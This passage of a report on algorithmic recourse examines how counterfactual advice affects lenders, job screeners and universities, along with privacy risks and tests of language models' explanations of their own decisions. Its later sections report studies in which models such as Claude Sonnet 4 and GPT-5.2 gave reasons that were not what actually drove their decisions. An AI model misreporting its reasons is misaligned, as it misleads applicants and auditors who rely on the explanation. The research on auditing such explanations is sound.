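if everybody's chance rises to the level at the boundary. In the bank's case these are 80 − 20 = 60 and 50 − 20 = 30 extra mistakes. To avoid any increase, the advice would have to take these applicants to a point where at least 80% of them repay.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial, but they treat refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one as equally harmful. Suppose a default loses the bank as much as a good loan earns. When the followers improve, the profit on 50 good loans covers the losses on 50 defaults, so the bank does no worse than if it had refused everyone. An error rate can't show whether giving 50 people loans they can repay and leaving 50 others with debts they can't is worse than refusing all 100. When the followers don't improve, the bank loses money and 80 people default,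 which is hard to defend on any measure.

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten kinds of model with three search methods on American census data. The average error rate rose in 28 of the 30 combinations, though some of these differences were within the margin of error. It rose from 21% to 30% with logistic regression and the method of Wachter and colleagues, but the same method lowered it from 15% to 5% with a model built from many decision trees. Nobody knows how these people would have fared after changing their data, so the researchers estimated it with another model and assumed that the changes were real improvements.

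A bank that expects people to follow its advice can protect itself by raising the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 100 and people can gain up to 10 points by following the advice. If the bank raises the mark to 110, applicants with 100 to 109 points have to do extra work for loans they would have got anyway, and those below 100 still can't reach the mark. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if following the advice improves nobody's finances, a bank with enough freedom to adjust its model can do no better than this. It makes the same decisions as it would without recourse, but its customers have more to do. If the changes improve people's finances, the same customers get loans but fewer of them default.

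### Changing a score without changing what it predicts

Whether advice improves anything depends on which features it tells people to change. Fokkema and colleagues repeat an example of a model that predicts Covid infection from symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the prediction, but it doesn't make the person less likely to be infected. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the lending example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

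Researchers often call this gaming, but it need not involve dishonesty. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues point out in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) that students may work hard for credentials that help them get into university but do not help them finish their degrees. The university would have little reason to blame the students if it had recommended those credentials.

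In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König and colleagues describe a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches programming, so it is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, because good programmers tend to be active there. Anyone can raise their activity with a tool that posts trivial changes every day.

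An ordinary counterfactual search ignores this difference. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues takes side effects into account, but it still looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

P(the model accepts her | her data, the action) ≥ t

where t is the required probability of success. A third method, improvement-focused recourse, replaces the model's decision with the fact it is meant to predict:

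P(she is qualified | her data, the action) ≥ t

This method would recommend the degree even if automated GitHub posts were an easier way to get an interview. The applicant has to make more effort, and the provider has to know what causes people to be qualified.

### When advice undoes itself

If many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it will no longer predict skill, and the company's next model may ignore it. Applicants who followed the advice will then have wasted their time. Models also change for other reasons, but here the advice causes the change.

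König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted, whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that this holds if, once a person's new data are known, knowing that she followed the advice doesn't help predict whether she is qualified.

A bank could check for effects on other customers by comparing the default rates of people who got loans after following its advice and people who had the same data from the start. If those who followed the advice default more often, the next model will probably give lower scores to everyone with such data, including customers who never received any advice.

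A recommendation can fail this test if it tells people to change an effect rather than a cause. In another of the paper's examples, patients in a closed psychiatric ward ask to spend a day outside. A model predicts their risk of self-harm from a general risk score and a short mood test taken that day. If refused patients learn to give better answers, the mood test becomes less predictive, and the retrained model relies more on the general score. Patients who followed the recommendation but have an unfavourable general score are then refused again.

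Advice to change only a cause can also fail if the model uses effects to decide whom to refuse. In the paper's example, a company interviews applicants who are at least 50% likely to be qualified. Of those without a degree, 45% are qualified, and they are exactly the ones active on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active, and 55% of them are qualified. The company therefore refuses only people with neither a degree nor activity, and advises them to get a degree. This helps them, since none were qualified before and about 18% are afterwards.

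But the people who followed the advice now look the same as other graduates. Suppose they account for 200 of the 1,000 records the company uses to retrain its model.

| Graduates in the new training data | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had a degree from the start | 400 | 220 |
| Got a degree on the company's advice | 200 | 36 |
| **Total** | **600** | **256 (43%)** |

Since 43% is below the cut-off, the new model rejects every graduate. People who were already qualified lose their interviews because others followed the company's advice.

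König and colleagues give three sets of conditions under which advice stays valid, all assuming that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once:

- Neither the model nor the advice uses any effects. This is the safest option, but the model may become much less accurate.
- The advice changes only causes, and chance decides the hidden influences afresh before the second decision, as with the weather on the day a patient applies.
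- The advice changes only causes, the hidden influences stay the same, and a person's data reveal as much about them after the change as before. This is the case, for example, when the hidden influences are simply added to the recorded ones. It fails for the graduates, because all of them are active on GitHub and their activity no longer reveals anything.

Real cases may lie between the last two, with some hidden influences persisting and others changing. Plečko and colleagues model this situation.

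In simulations, König and colleagues retrained models on data, a third of which came from followers. With ordinary counterfactual explanations and with the method of Karimi and colleagues, the share of followers whom the model accepted fell sharply, by nearly 80% in a setting based on real college grades. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance did not fall in any setting. However, the researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the other methods always recommended changing effects. The simulations show how badly such advice can fail, but they don't measure how often providers give it.

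A provider that keeps retraining its model may never reach a stable one. Avasarala and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on people's responses to the previous version. On data from Taiwan, the model settled within a few rounds. On partly artificial loan data, it never settled when people responded strongly, so the requirements for applicants would have kept changing. Both simulations assumed that the lender knew how the features affected one another.

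### Following the advice for 50 rounds

Altmeyer and colleagues simulated a provider giving advice repeatedly. In each of 50 rounds, 5% of the people the model rejected followed their advice exactly, and the provider then updated its model. Nobody new joined the population.

The models got worse at classifying people they had not been trained on. On data about credit card defaults, the average F-score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.1 in the worst case. On one artificial dataset, the final models classified up to nearly a quarter of people differently from the original models, so some people's results changed because of what others had done.

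In an illustration by Altmeyer and colleagues, the decision boundary moved towards the people the model had refused, so later applicants needed smaller changes. In the job example, the retrained model became stricter. The results differ because Altmeyer and colleagues assumed that the provider counts everyone who follows the advice as a success in the training data, while König and colleagues assumed that it learns who is really qualified. A lender finds out who repays only after months or years, so its model might first become too lenient and then too strict.

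Altmeyer and colleagues describe such effects as external costs, the economist's term for costs that one person's choice imposes on others. They propose adding these costs to the search, which would then minimise

(distance from the desired decision) + λ₁ × (cost to the recipient) + λ₂ × (cost to others)

All three versions tested lead to advice that takes people further past the boundary. They clearly reduced the damage on artificial data but helped less on real data. The drawback is that the recipient has to change more than she needs to for her own loan.

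Without such a correction, the provider might stop giving advice once it notices the losses, and later applicants would get none. In his dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) argues that "first come, first serve" is not an optimal policy for recourse.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

The effect on others is most direct when places are limited. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 university places, and the lowest successful score is 70. The university correctly tells 30 unsuccessful applicants that a score of 70 would have been enough. All 30 reach exactly 70 and apply again, alongside the others. Thirty-nine people still score higher, so the 30 and the person who originally got in with 70 now compete for one place. If the university draws lots, each has about a 3% chance.

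*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) found the same problem on four real and two artificial datasets. Advice aimed at the old cut-off was barely better than doing nothing. Jabbari's method predicts how far the cut-off will rise and sets higher targets, which can differ from person to person. It can also advise some people not to try, which saves them wasted effort.

Higher targets raised the success rate but required more effort. In the Californian income data, when the largest change anyone would make increased sixfold, the success rate among initially unsuccessful people rose from 9.6% to 51.4% and their average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target achieved about the same success rate with an average effort of 0.61.

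The method also treated men and women differently on the Adult data. It gave advice to 84% of the men who could have reached the old cut-off, compared with 67% of the women. Men's chances of success rose by about 23 percentage points and women's by 11.

Jabbari measures only the results of people who were rejected at first. But when the number of places is fixed, each of them who succeeds displaces somebody else. On the German credit data, 40% of applicants could be accepted, and 31.2% of the rest succeeded after following the advice they were given. That is about 19% of all applicants, so nearly half of the people accepted at first must have lost their places. If the changes made people better qualified, the institution gains, but the people who lost their places do not, and they would have to make changes of their own to compete for them again.

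People who follow their advice are more likely to succeed when fewer others follow theirs. When only half of the recipients in the German data followed their advice, the total effort halved, but the success rate fell only from 31.2% to 20.9%. An honest institution with limited places would therefore tell recipients in its letter how many others are receiving similar advice.

### Groups that grow apart

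Advice can also make groups less alike. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, imagine a lender that advises men to improve their credit scores and women to get more education, because those are the easiest changes for each group. Both groups get loans, but the two groups now depend on different qualifications. If an economic crisis makes it hard to improve a credit score, men will suffer more.

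To measure segregation, Gao and Lakkaraju add the average distances from men who repay to women who repay and to women who default, then subtract the average distance from men who repay to men who default. In an artificial example with two features, this index rose from 2.90 to 3.23 when everyone made the smallest sufficient change, and to 3.42 when the search also required plausible data. Plausibility, normally a mark of quality, increased segregation here because the most plausible target for each person resembled successful members of their own group.

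Gao and Lakkaraju propose "balanced" advice, which directs people towards data that are common among successful members of both groups. In the same example, this advice reduced the index to 2.35. They prove that ordinary advice always increases segregation and balanced advice always reduces it, but only when the groups' data form neat rectangles and the model is perfectly accurate. They also assume that everyone can and does follow the advice, which they describe as the worst case for segregation.

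Equal recourse costs do not prevent this, since two groups can make equal efforts in different directions. But a difference between groups isn't always harmful, because people may choose to specialise. An auditor who finds a rising index should therefore ask whether the groups chose their routes or simply followed the instructions in the letters.

### When the counterfactual is a real person

Search methods that copy a real customer's data into the explanation can expose that customer. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been a 58-year-old divorced vet in the same town with an income of €71,000. The explanation doesn't name the vet, but a reader who recognizes the description learns the vet's income.

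*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) summarises research by Goethals, Sörensen and Martens on this risk, which they call an explanation linkage attack. They propose making explanations k-anonymous, so that each one fits at least k people in the data. The letter might then say "aged 50 to 59, works in health care, earns €65,000 to €80,000" instead of describing the vet.

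This protects the vet but gives the applicant a worse explanation. If the bank accepts only people who earn at least €68,000, she could reach the range in her letter and still be refused. Goethals and her co-authors introduced purity, a measure of whether anonymised explanations are still valid. They found that anonymising only the explanations preserves their quality better than anonymising the whole dataset.

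*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a less encouraging test, which applied its own version of this remedy, with k set to 2, to several existing methods. In most cases this protected people's sensitive data better, but far fewer explanations remained valid. The two findings are compatible, because Goethals and her co-authors compared two ways of anonymising, while this test compared anonymised explanations with the originals. The paper also describes a gap in the protection. If everyone who fits an explanation shares a sensitive trait, a reader learns that trait even without knowing which of them the explanation was based on.

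Anonymising explanations probably won't reduce their quality equally for all recipients. A narrow range of ages and incomes will cover ten customers if a bank has many similar ones, but the range has to be much wider if it has few, as it may for a small ethnic minority, and the advice becomes vaguer. But people in small groups are also the easiest to recognise from an exact record, so they would be the most exposed without anonymisation. A provider that anonymises its explanations should therefore compare their validity between groups.

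### What a collection of explanations can reveal

Even explanations that copy nobody's record can reveal information about people in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) warns that outsiders could use explanations to infer whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. That alone can be sensitive, for example if a lender trained its model on people who had asked for help with their debts. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found that one method of inferring this worked better when the explanations resembled the training data more closely, so realistic explanations are riskier for the people in that data.

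Explanations can also help someone copy the model, because each one shows a point at which the decision changes. *What If, But Privately* (2025) cites several papers on this risk. A competitor could save the cost of developing its own model, and a dishonest applicant could test false applications on the copy without the provider noticing.

The applicant also has a privacy interest, since she normally has to share her own data to get an explanation. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) studies ways to protect her privacy and notes that most earlier work focused on protecting the institution's data.

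These risks grow with the number and precision of the explanations, and so do the benefits to recipients and auditors.

| Choice | Who gains | Who pays or is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Several explanations instead of one | The recipient, who can pick a route that suits her | The provider and the people in its training data |
| Real customers' data as explanations | The recipient, who gets a realistic target | Those customers |
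| Many queries | Recipients who suspect an error, and auditors | The provider and the people in its training data |
| Ranges instead of exact values | The people in the training data | The recipient, whose target is less certain, and auditors, who can't see exactly where decisions change |

Auditors can avoid much of this conflict by working under a duty of confidentiality, on the provider's premises if necessary. They can then examine thousands of exact counterfactuals without publishing any. A provider that refuses them access, citing its customers' privacy, should have to explain why this arrangement would not protect those customers.

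Recipients are harder to accommodate because a provider can't control a letter after sending it. The provider can avoid using real customers' records and limit how many explanations each person gets, but people can still pool their letters. Refused applicants who pool letters to look for contradictions need a large and varied collection of exact explanations, and someone trying to copy the model would need the same kind of collection.

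## Checking explanations that a language model gives of its own decisions

The methods described so far find an explanation by running the model on altered applications until it accepts one. A provider that uses a language model to make decisions can skip this search and, after the model rejects an application, ask it, "What would have changed your decision?" The model will write a fluent answer by predicting plausible words, as it does for any other text, but nobody has checked whether it would accept the application with the changes it suggests.

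### Testing the answer

An auditor or the provider can test such an explanation in five steps:

1. Give the model the application and record its decision.
2. Ask for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.
3. Make that change and submit the altered application in a fresh session. In the old session, the model's earlier answers could influence the new decision.
4. Record whether the decision flips.
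5. If it does, try smaller changes and record whether one of them would have been enough.

The last step is hard for a real application, which can be altered in countless ways. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made it manageable by using tasks with only two to four features, so that they could ask the model about every possible case. One task was to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000, which gave 80 ages × 24 levels of education = 1,920 cases. They measured how far a successful explanation overshot:

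excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's suggestion, and x* is the nearest case that gets the other decision. The distance d is the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range. Suppose the model predicts a low income for a 25-year-old, and the nearest case with a high prediction is a 29-year-old with the same education. If the model suggests an age of 45, its suggestion is at a distance of (20/79) / 2 = 0.127, while the nearest case is at (4/79) / 2 = 0.025. The excess is about 0.10, or a tenth of the largest possible distance.

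### Changes that work and changes that are small

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The other two tasks were to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers asked the models for explanations in two ways.

| | Asked for a change | Asked for the smallest change |
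|---|---|---|
| Income explanations that flipped the decision, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Explanations that found the smallest sufficient change, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's successful explanations (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

Without an instruction to keep the change small, the models usually gave explanations that were true but of little use. When o3 had to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. A bank could likewise tell an applicant, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with an income of €500,000. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually proposed one too small to alter the decision, so an applicant who followed such advice exactly would be refused again.

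The most likely cause of these failures is that models are bad at predicting their own answers. None of 30 written records of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning included an attempt to predict its own decision, and they often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own decisions raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Inconsistent decisions explained few of the failures, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The distance measure was also not too difficult for the stronger models, since o3 picked the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

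### What has changed with newer models

These models are now old, and larger or newer ones might explain their decisions more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models by asking them to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When a model first had to name the key evidence for its decision, its edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they flipped fewer decisions. A provider could therefore use such a prompt to make its explanations look better while making them less accurate.

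Larger models still often misjudge their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether a certain edit would change their answer. A model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change, so the study subtracted the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case. The best model averaged 0.147 on the resulting scale, where 0 is no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence would not change their answer, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs with GPT-5.5 and all ten with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

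*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also found no significant improvement in self-reports from small models to frontier ones. The frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that the frontier models draw on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps a second model predict what the first will decide in a similar case:

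gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about its own behavior that other models' explanations lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

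An explanation can improve guesses about similar cases without showing where the decision boundary lies, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. A recipient who wants recourse needs to know where the boundary is. For example, knowing that a bank considers income doesn't tell a loan applicant how much she needs to earn.

Training can improve these explanations. *Macro* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for good explanations made them valid 12.55% more often and slightly smaller, which eases the trade-off found in 2025. Zeng and colleagues also improved three families of models by training them on questions about their own behaviour. However, a trained Qwen model could sometimes predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so the gains may not come from self-knowledge.

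A provider can also avoid relying on a language model's self-knowledge by using it to suggest ideas for an ordinary search. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026), a language model proposes several changes, and a program tests each one on the model that makes the decisions and keeps only those that work.

### Influences that the model leaves out

A tested counterfactual can still omit something that affected the decision. Many language models write out their reasoning before they decide, and a provider might treat this text as a record of everything that affected the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is complete in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. Their program suggests possible influences, writes two versions of each application that differ in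 one of them, and compares the decisions. When the decisions differ, it checks whether the model cited that influence as a reason. The researchers called an influence unstated if the model cited it in at most 30% of these responses.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, but approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

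The unstated effects of gender and race favoured women and minorities, as in most recent name-swap audits. Other unstated effects could work against minorities. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.8 points more often when they seemed proficient in English, without giving this as a reason, and language can be a proxy for ethnicity or national origin.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature unusually often, in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But it sometimes added that such a feature was irrelevant, and that claim needs testing as much as a failure to mention the feature does.

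Mayne, Kang and colleagues give a clear example of a model stating a false reason for its decision. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

Misleading explanations don't necessarily conceal protected attributes in particular. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that, for income predictions, such explanations were no more common when sex, race or age changed between the two cases, but were about 1.4 times as common when education changed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which a Claude model's answer depended most on the patient's living conditions and medical history. The model's explanations often omitted both but always cited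 the physical examination, which had little effect on the answer.

An auditor can't conclude that sex played no part in a decision just because the model's explanation doesn't mention it. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the final answers was below 0.6 in most cases. The auditor still needs the flip test, which finds only the influences she thinks to test.

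### Language models as narrators

A provider can make decisions with a conventional model, find explanations with a search algorithm, and use a language model only to put the result into plain words. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with counterfactuals generated by DiCE. A model with 32 billion parameters reported all the changes correctly in 86.5% of cases on the Adult income data and 59% on data about passengers of the *Titanic*. The best results, 99.5% and 78.5%, came from having one small trained model write three drafts and another compare and merge them. In one example, a draft attributed the new prediction partly to age, which had not changed, and the second model removed the error.

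These scores come from a structured list that the model produces along with its text, so the text may contain further errors. Readers may not notice these errors. Fifteen people gave the 32-billion-parameter model's texts average ratings of 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity.

Errors can also fall unequally on different groups. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to explain unfavourable decisions from SHAP scores, which measure how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of the push correctly 98.6% of the time, but the two smallest models did so only 71% and 76% of the time. Most of these mistakes were what the researchers call "plausible falsehoods", which present a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision.

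In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that employers want more. More women than men had this much experience, so GPT-4o-mini correctly described whether the most important feature helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex from GPT-4o-mini would not have prevented this, because the error came from the experience figure.

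Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate, but when researchers gave it the race of rejected law school applicants, it told 38% of non-white applicants, and only 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part. These statements took up space in texts limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' texts covered 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when the researchers withheld race and gender. A provider should therefore choose an accurate model to write the texts and also withhold protected attributes from it.

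A program can also check each text against the calculated explanation. The one in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the value, direction and rank of each feature from the text and reports any mismatches so that the text can be corrected. For a counterfactual with only one or two changes, a fixed template would be even safer.

A language model's explanation can be correct and still not help the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whom American public housing rules exclude on two independent grounds, because they have too much money and because they own a suitable home. A language model's explanation mentioned only the money. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would still be refused because of the home.

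Arunkumar V tested 20 models on access requests and benefit applications. An explanation counted as adequate if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the refusal. Where a refusal could have several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave adequate explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, and open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier models' average fell to 84%. The test is lenient because an explanation can pass without stating the right change. When 13 models, most of them small, addressed the person directly, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of explanations.

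Asking a second language model to check the reasons didn't reveal the problem. Three such judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, because the reasons were usually true. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. A provider that holds the rules can do better by calculating every reason and giving the narrator the full list. Three small models that received this list wrote adequate explanations 95% of the time.

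### When the same application gets different answers

If a language model makes the decision, an altered application that passes one test may not pass again, because the result may depend on the wording of the prompt or on the random sampling that models use to choose words. Across the 50 rewordings in the income task, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. An application altered by the smallest sufficient change normally falls in that band, so it is the most likely to pass one test and fail another.

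A provider can deal with this by repeating the test and recommending a larger change than the minimum. Suppose a bank's model refuses an application in 19 of 20 runs with varied wording. With €3,000 more income it accepts 12 of 20, and with €4,000 more it accepts all 20. The bank could truthfully write, "With €4,000 more income and no other changes, our system accepted your application in all 20 tests." It shouldn't write that the applicant would certainly have got the loan. If the runs are a fair sample of how the bank uses the model, 20 acceptances out of 20 give 95% confidence only that the true acceptance rate is above 86%. To be equally confident that the rate is above 95%, the bank would need 59 acceptances out of 59.

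Now suppose the model accepts her original application in 8 of the 20 runs. No change in her income is needed to explain the refusal, because another run might have approved her as she is. The bank should tell her this and have a person review the case. The bank could make the results more consistent by using the same wording every time and turning off random sampling, but the choice of wording would still have decided her case.

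The bank should also describe the model's explanation accurately, for example by presenting it as text the model produced about the decision and stating which parts the bank has tested. If the bank presents untested text as the reason for the refusal, it may fall short of European law, which requires it to explain the procedure and principles actually applied. The bank must keep the exact prompts, sampling settings and model version so that anyone can repeat its tests later.
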